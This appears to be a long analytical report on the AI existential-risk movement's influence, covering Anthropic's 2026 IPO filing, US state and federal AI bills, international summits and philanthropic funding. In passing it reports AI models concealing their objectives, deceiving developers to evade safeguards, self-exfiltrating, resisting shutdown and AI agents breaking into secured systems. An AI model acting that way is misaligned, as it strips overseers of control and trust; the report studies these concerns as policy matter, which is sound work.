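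The opposite complaint is that the warnings are terrible marketing. An opinion piece on the website Dossier, published around the midterm elections, accused Dario Amodei of "panicking the masses" about his own product and asked him to stop making the case against the industry. It cited a July 2026 Gallup survey in which only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In the same survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which suggests that Amodei's talk of catastrophe was not the public's main grievance. Both complaints can be true if the warnings frighten voters and impress investors.

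The argument is weakest where it infers from people's motives that their claim is false. A financial interest is a reason to trust someone less, but it doesn't make what they say false. That reason applies equally to Sacks, who was a venture capitalist for many years before he told the public not to worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were also warning about existential risk from AI long before anyone was selling chatbots.

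### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 was a partial test of the marketing charge. A company selling shares in the United States has to publish a prospectus, the S-1, that lists the risks to its business. Its directors have to sign the document, and investors can sue if it hides something important. The State of AI, a small news site, observed in September that Anthropic had until then risked little by discussing existential risk, and that doing so had helped it stand out from its rivals.

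Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some of its own staff shared this concern. The company also said that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, which might make their alignment harder to measure, and warned that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry.

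The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing took up 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX's took up 38 of about 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's section and 15,600 in Meta's equivalent. Length is weak evidence of sincerity, since lawyers add risks to protect the company. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. But according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School found this one unusual because Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that AI's capabilities might outpace its safety.

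Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the movement's fears, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most problems of alignment as ordinary engineering, and played down the danger "quite a lot". If extinction were a sales pitch for investors, Anthropic should have pressed it hardest in the prospectus, but the company was more muted there than its chief executive had been all autumn. The founders did use safety to sell the company, but they advertised its carefulness rather than the threat of extinction. In a letter to prospective shareholders, they called Anthropic "deeply values-driven" and said they had founded it largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

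### What the share price can show

Investors were not put off, and Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The closing price was 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price. Headlines about a $2 trillion company were based on the opening price. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion.

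A first-day rise of 17% is fairly common, because companies tend to set the offer price a little low. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that it was more impressive on a day when American share indexes fell to a seven-month low. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, gives reasons for the gloom, including debt, spending on data centres, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier and a new Congress, many of whose members had campaigned against data centres.

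None of this shows what investors thought about extinction, because share prices can hardly reflect it. Suppose an investor believes AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. That belief lowers the value of Anthropic's shares to her, but it lowers the value of her cash, bonds and other shares in the same proportion, so she has no reason to swap one for another. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if the company's AI kills everyone. Shareholders can therefore ignore the question in the headline of Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

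Investors can't ignore harms that they would survive but that would lose them money, such as lawsuits, bans and public backlash. Economists would look for these with an event study, which compares a share's movement just after news with the movement expected from the rest of the market. They can't run one on Anthropic's shares for the warnings of September 2026, because the shares were not yet trading. Prediction markets on the company's value did exist, and Mowshowitz reports that they implied a fall of about 4% after disappointing quarterly revenue.

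The wider market offers only weak evidence of the movement's influence. The Nasdaq fell 11% in early October, some weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. That is a long delay for a reaction to news that was widely known within days. Technology shares also fell after the midterms, which WGCU attributes to investors expecting the new Congress to crack down on the industry. If WGCU is right, the movement can affect share prices when its warnings seem likely to lead to legislation. But voters' anger about data centres influenced the election at least as much as the movement did.

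### The cost of the warnings

Anthropic's most visible losses came from a different dispute, over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute shows that the company will sometimes give up money for a principle, but it concerned limits on military use of AI rather than the risk of extinction.

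Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* ("Anthropic goes public and warns investors"), which draws on Politico's reporting, says the prospectus warned that the company's public statements on safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa trouble for its staff. Most of these were risks that had not yet led to losses. The statements may also hurt Anthropic in court. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued it and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, and Anthropic's years of public warnings will make it difficult for the company to claim it didn't know about the danger.

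Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold in a year. No one has shown how much of that revenue, if any, came from its reputation for taking danger seriously, so the claim that the warnings pay for themselves remains unproven. The flotation counts against the cruder charge that executives predict extinction to excite investors. It is still consistent with a milder charge, that a company profits from being known as the responsible member of a frightening industry.

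The listing also created a better test of Amodei's sincerity. At the opening ceremony he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Shareholders can't easily make the company break Amodei's promise, because a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. If slowing down ever means holding back a profitable model, those bills will probably influence the decision more than shareholder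 votes will.

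## Laws and government decisions

Governments have addressed existential risk from AI far more often than they have met the movement's demands. By early December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. No major government had required a licence to train such a model, paused frontier development or banned superintelligence. Governments usually enacted only the mildest part of a stronger proposal.

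### The licensing idea

On 16 May 2023, a Senate subcommittee gave a friendly hearing to a bold proposal from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the best-known AI company. He said he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability and take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he thought the agency could be American or global. According to SecurityWeek, he also wanted it to address the movement's central fear by blocking models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", which means copying themselves and escaping from the company's computers.

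Senators at the hearing liked Altman's testimony. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, calling Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs". The law firm Pillsbury lists three Democrats and one Republican, Lindsey Graham, who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that companies building "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" would have to register with an independent body, which would license and audit them. Like the pause letter of March 2023, the framework called for a dedicated regulator, audits and legal liability for harm, but it did not include a pause.

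These ideas could also have come from outside the movement. The executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, had told a House committee in June that a new agency might have to license AI software. Many senators also wanted to avoid repeating what they saw as the mistake of leaving social media unregulated. The framework never became law. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a database entry based on a copy from September 2024, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

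Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and campaigners. They led to a roadmap in May 2024 that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the roadmap included little about guardrails. They think several AI bills failed partly because the secrecy kept the press and the public from understanding what was at stake. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the private meetings from the start, so they are not neutral judges of their results.

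### The lobbying of 2024

By the time the roadmap appeared, the licensing idea had lost much of its support. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 1,552 lobbyists working on AI in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023. These figures count a person once for each client, and 2,136 different people lobbied on AI in 2023. They also cover lobbyists for anyone with an interest in AI, so they don't measure how many opposed safety rules.

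A loose alliance led by IBM and Meta opposed strict AI rules, arguing that AI was more a business opportunity than a danger and that such rules would hand America's lead to China. Its other members included Nvidia, the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of that firm's founders met lawmakers and White House officials early in 2024, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). By May, Axios (2024) was reporting that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were visiting Congress more often.

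Much of this work looked like teaching. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* quotes Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at a software trade group, as saying that "we are pushing on an open door" because members wanted to learn about AI. Safety advocates had got through the same door a year earlier, but lawmakers could now get a more cheerful account of AI from someone else. (Philanthropists worried about catastrophe were paying for some congressional staff in those years, so the industry was not the only side with money in the building.)

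Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier models. In 2024 he told Politico that being scared was not enough to write a law, and that he needed to know what harm the law was supposed to stop. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had talked with IBM and its allies for months, called licensing "the wrong path". He said his colleagues in Congress no longer expected "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

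The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but later events support Lieu's own explanation. By late 2026 he was planning to push a bill requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and Obernolte had introduced one that would let the government suspend work on a dangerous model. The industry still had plenty of lobbyists, but AI agents had by then broken into real organisations, so Lieu could cite a specific harm. The lack of such an example in 2024 may have hurt the movement as much as its opponents' money did.

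### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden acted without waiting for Congress and used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold was about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. Companies also had to share the results of their safety tests.

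Advocates had asked for the government to have the power to stop dangerous AI training, but President Biden's 2023 executive order only required developers to notify the government of it. The rest of the long order dealt with discrimination, jobs, privacy and immigration, reflecting the influence of other groups, including the AI ethics camp. Industry groups called the order burdensome, and Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it.

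Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Existential risk probably had little to do with his decision, since the order was his predecessor's and Republicans objected most loudly to what they saw as its left-wing social aims. An executive order needs no votes in Congress, so Biden could adopt it quickly and Trump could revoke it just as fast.

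One detail survived. Lawmakers used the figure of 10²⁶ operations again in California's two bills and in the main House bill of 2026.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came closest to giving the movement what it wanted. The Center for AI Safety's campaign arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Amendments that August dropped a proposed state regulator and made it harder for the attorney general to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for these changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, still opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it.

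Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. A year later to the day, he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
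| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write it, follow it and publish it |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of one | None |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely | None |
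| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The dropped clauses would have let a court or an auditor overrule a company's judgement. Under SB 53, a company must describe how it handles catastrophic risk and then follow that plan, but it writes the plan itself.

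Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't fit well with his later decision to sign SB 53. He said SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is an argument for a broader law, but SB 53 also concentrates on the largest developers. He more likely changed his mind because SB 53 left out the duty of care and audits, which had provoked most of the industry's opposition to SB 1047. Signing was also politically safer the second time, because a panel of experts he appointed after the veto had recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

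SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The next month a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own plan required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the plan. The dispute exposed a weakness in the law, which holds companies to plans that they write themselves and can word vaguely.

Leicht had warned the movement against "poisoned wins" in the states. He was wrong about the politics, at least in California, where the second bill, SB 53, passed with much less resistance than the first. He also doubted that state laws would change what the leading developers do, and he may still be right about that, because SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies had already promised to do.

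### States against Washington

The movement's largest victory in Congress was helping to defeat a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. The margin exaggerates the moratorium's unpopularity, because even its chief supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. He had been negotiating a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to save state laws protecting children and musicians, but she withdrew from their deal before the vote. Child safety groups and forty state attorneys general had objected to the moratorium. Existential-risk campaigners were one part of a large alliance, and the moratorium would probably have failed without the campaigners.

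Republicans tried to attach a similar block to the defence bill that winter but gave up (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money.

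A president can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out within days, so Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) overstated the order's effect when they wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that it "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the conflict that followed. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The original act concerned discrimination more than catastrophe, but its replacement suggests that the threat of a lawsuit can have some of the same effect as a ban on state AI laws.

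New York enacted the RAISE Act despite Trump's opposition and heavy industry lobbying. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, shortly after Trump's order, but only once legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers still have to report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The act does not take effect until January 2027.

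Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, another bill on frontier model safety, before June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats it as background to the federal proposals that followed. By then states could copy each other's bills, so a new bill is weaker evidence than the first one was that the movement persuaded lawmakers.

Interest has extended beyond Democratic states. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He withdrew the bill in 2026 but plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

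The industry objects that companies can't follow 50 sets of rules. Its trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, and estimated that a single federal standard would save the government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the saving depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. Few of the 131 laws deal with catastrophic risk, so preempting those few would leave most of the differing state rules in place.

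### Congress takes up catastrophe again

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the White House's change in tone on AI dangers to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials had dismissed such dangers for months, and their main AI policy had been to block state safety laws. After the announcement, the president signed an order on AI security. According to TVW, the resulting arrangement lets developers voluntarily submit frontier models to intelligence agencies for screening before release. This sequence suggests that Mythos influenced the administration more than three years of argument had.

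In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required safety disclosures, incident reports and checks by independent verification organisations. In exchange, it would have blocked similar state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock, a lawyer sympathetic to safety rules, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that blocking state laws made it, as written, worse than nothing. Fiefia also objected to the block, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

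The two representatives introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to stop the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is close to the power that advocates had wanted since 2023, though it depends on an official finding that the danger is imminent.

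The bill's definitions are some of the best evidence that the movement has influenced legislative text. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, companies would have to report a "loss of control", or a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. The wording closely resembles SB 53's. Legislators worried about jobs or deepfakes would have had no reason to write it. By November Trahan was also adding disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the process at the centre of I. J. Good's 1965 argument.

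*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that talks on a safety bill had stalled before the election. The same day, Trump signed his accord with Altman, Dario Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. According to the Associated Press, the accord allowed for later regulation, while Trump encouraged the industry to police itself. Advocates had asked for outside checks for years and now had them in writing, but with no penalty for companies that ignored them. The summer's hacking incidents and the approaching election are enough to explain why both sides wanted an agreement.

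### The Sanders proposals

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar went much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules. The bill came closer than any earlier one in Congress to what MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had demanded.

The bill bans AI systems that meet certain criteria. According to Crowell & Moring, these include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to switch the system off. OpenAI's agents had already met the criterion on secured systems in July, and companies say their current models can speed up AI research. Whether the ban would cover existing systems therefore depends largely on how many of the criteria a system must meet.

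Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it in a poll of more than 1,300 by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. The results may reflect the general popularity of a slowdown more than support for this bill, which few respondents can have read.

Sanders has also demanded a national moratorium on new data centres. The two measures have different supporters and would do different things, but he presents both as resistance to "Big Tech oligarchs". His proposals are evidence that the movement has reached politicians who also have longstanding disputes with large companies. Ro Khanna, one of the bill's co-sponsors, is reportedly preparing another bill that would make it a crime to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations.

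### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. These majorities let them put almost anything on the agenda, but they will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto by Trump.

Much of the first month's activity concerned procedure. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for Senate leader for a "day one plan" on AI and proposed a special committee. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes his worry that "There's a perception that we haven't done anything." Schumer's challenger, Chris Van Hollen, promised to pursue basic safety legislation in his first 100 days. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes his call for mandatory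 independent evaluation of the leading companies. He also wanted them to be liable for risks from models they use only internally, where the movement expects self-improving AI to appear first. Schumer won on 1 December. He has promised an ambitious agenda but has not said whether he supports a special committee. Some incoming House chairs are lobbying against one in their chamber because it would take work away from them.

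More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Cruz, who had fought to block state AI laws, now says he hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

On 19 November Trahan reversed the most disputed part of the FRONTIER Act. Under her new version, federal law would be a floor, overriding only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The floor would give safety groups what they asked for in June, but it would remove industry's main reason to support a federal law and perhaps Trump's reason to sign one. Broadband Breakfast asks whether companies would benefit from a floor if they still had to follow different rules in different states.

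The AI measures closest to becoming federal law in December were about chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package. Together they would restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and help officials trace where chips end up. Parts of the movement would welcome the bills, since Amodei wants to deny China such chips and MIRI's proposed treaty depends on knowing where they are. But a scandal over Huang's affair with a suspected Chinese spy gave Congress a much more immediate motive. In 2025, before the scandal, a similar bill failed after Nvidia lobbied against it, although the arguments about AI were much the same.

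### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Critics have objected to nearly every proposal since 2023 on the grounds that it would protect established AI companies from competition. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument in June 2023 in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He compared the campaign for AI rules with Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought alcohol was evil and bootleggers supported because it removed their legal competitors. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect their companies from start-ups and free software.

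The economic reasoning behind this is sound, because an audit or a legal department costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs Google. Almost any rule with fixed costs therefore favours large companies. A licensing requirement can go further and keep new companies out altogether.

The usual reply to the claim that SB 1047 would have protected large companies from competition is that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen's own firm. The bill also exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, which covered nearly every start-up. Opponents answered that start-ups would suffer indirectly, because many build on models that Meta gives away, and Meta might stop if it became liable for what other people did with them.

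This reply counters the claim that safety rules in general benefit the largest companies, but it is weaker on licensing. Altman asked for licensing, which would have kept rivals out, and his company then opposed a bill that would have exposed it to audits and lawsuits. Andreessen's theory predicts that combination, but so does OpenAI's own explanation that it wanted one federal system instead of separate rules in every state. The two bills that became law in California and New York are harder to describe as benefiting the largest companies, because their main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

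Supporters of a national AI standard also cite small businesses. Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, argued for such a standard in December 2026, telling a panel that conflicting state rules burden smaller firms most. The CCIA's members, which include some of the largest technology companies, also want one.

Stoller (2026), a campaigner against monopolies, makes a different charge in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*. He accepts that AI is improving and that some dangerous events have taken place, but argues that executives have engineered a panic and are using it to decide how the public governs them. He notes that they are probably losing money and face cheaper Chinese competitors, which gives them a motive to seek protection. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 doesn't refute this, because a company can oppose a law that others wrote and still want to write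 one itself. The September accord fits Stoller's complaint well, since the companies' heads signed it and chose not to bind themselves to anything. The state laws and the Sanders bill fit it badly, because legislators wrote them, sometimes over the companies' objections.

### Summits and institutes

Internationally, the movement made its largest gains early. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Advocates had hoped for international oversight but got a shared statement of concern, a scientific report and a promise to meet again.

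The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more definite commitments. Sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. The second promise amounted to a conditional pause, though each company would decide when the condition was met. No government could enforce these promises, but the plans became the basis for SB 53's main requirement.

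By the Paris summit in February 2025, the hosts had dropped "safety" from the title, and the next summit, in New Delhi a year later, had "impact" in its name. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Leicht thought the governments had ruled out any lasting agreement. The shift away from safety had causes besides the movement's failings. France wanted to attract investment for its own AI companies, and the United States had a new president.

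Within days of the Paris meeting, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Despite the new name, the institute continued testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, the work the existential-risk movement cared about most, so the movement lost less than the AI ethics camp did. In June 2025 the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

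### Europe's law and China's dialogue

The EU AI Act goes further than any American law. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, classified AI by its use and had no special rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to add some, and the release of ChatGPT also made their absence hard to defend. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with a code of conduct, partly to help European start-ups such as Mistral. They won some concessions, but the Act kept the binding duties.

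The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Meta refused to sign it. The act's duties took effect in August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the European market. No American regulator can yet do either on grounds of catastrophic risk.

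After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. China's statement called the talks an AI dialogue. Neither government agreed to any limits. Amodei had called for talks of this kind in an essay two weeks earlier. The essay is very unlikely to have caused the summit, which diplomats had spent months preparing, but it may have helped put AI on the agenda.

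### How far each case got

In these cases, the movement's strictest demands have mostly gone no further than written text. Only the EU's duties are now backed by a regulator that can both inspect and punish a frontier developer.

| Furthest step | Case | What it contains of the movement's demands | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Schumer's forums, 2023 | A hearing for the warnings | Led to a roadmap mostly about funding |
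| Agenda | US–China dialogue, 2026 | Talks and an incident channel | No agreed limits |
| Text | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Licences, audits and liability | Never enacted |
| Text | SB 1047, 2024 | Duty of care, shutdown and audits | Passed by the legislature, then vetoed |
| Text | FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Incident reports, verification and emergency orders | Under revision, without its Republican author's agreement |
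| Text | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | A permanent ban and a temporary pause | Introduced |
| Text | Chip export bills, 2026 | Limits on China's access to advanced chips | Cleared for the defence package, not yet passed |
| Adoption, since reversed | Biden's order, 2023 | Notice of large training runs and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Adoption, voluntary | Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024 | Recognition of catastrophic risk, and company promises | No means of enforcement |
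| Adoption, voluntary | White House accord, 2026 | Internal and external auditors | No penalties |
| Adoption | Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Rules on frontier model safety | Passed by the legislature |
| Adoption | RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety plans and 72-hour incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Adoption | SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection | In force, with one public accusation of a breach |
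| Enforcement, powers available | EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Fines possible since August 2026 |

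## Grants, lobbying and election spending

For most of its history, the movement spent its money on research and on people who could advise governments. In 2026 some of its members and an AI company that shares its fears also spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. The money secured access to officials more reliably than it got laws passed or candidates elected.

Under American law, a charity can pay for research, training and limited lobbying, but it can't support a candidate. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby freely and do some election work without naming its donors, so critics call its funds "dark money". A super PAC has to name its donors.

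### Open Philanthropy's grants

The movement's largest donor has long been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described several of its grants connected with AI:

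| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI, for work on safety | $30 million |
| 2019 | CSET, the Georgetown University think tank, for its launch | $55 million |
| 2020 | Center for a New American Security, for the researcher Paul Scharre | Not given |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million |
| 2022 | The first Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million |
| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million |
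| April 2023 | RAND, a large think tank, for research on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million |

These grants add up to about $141 million, but they aren't annual totals, because Open Philanthropy made many others. More than two-thirds of the money went to CSET, which also studies computer chips, China and military technology, so it is hard to tell how much Open Philanthropy spent on existential risk alone.

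A broad think tank may have helped the movement more than a narrow one, since officials consult it for reasons other than existential risk. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later oversaw technology and national security policy in Joe Biden's White House, then became head of RAND. In September 2023 he joined the five-member trust that helps govern Anthropic.

### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries, which a 1970 law allows nonprofits to do. Open Philanthropy effectively created the institute in 2022, and by October 2023 more than a dozen of its AI fellows were working in these placements. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal,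 who had just proposed licensing AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push Congress towards licensing, which only a few large companies could cope with. Two of those companies had close ties to Open Philanthropy. It had given money to OpenAI, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

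Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that it had played no active role in screening or placing the fellows, and denied that the funders or their grantees wanted to make money. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no particular policy goals and did not select applicants for their views on long-term AI risks. Both men pointed out that other groups also pay for fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot added that government offices needed technical experts partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists, and that he would prefer the offices to hire their own experts.

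The defence is stronger on money than on ideas. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", which doesn't fit a scheme to enrich Anthropic. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also promised ideological diversity. A programme that recruits through a close-knit network may also end up with like-minded fellows without screening for their views.

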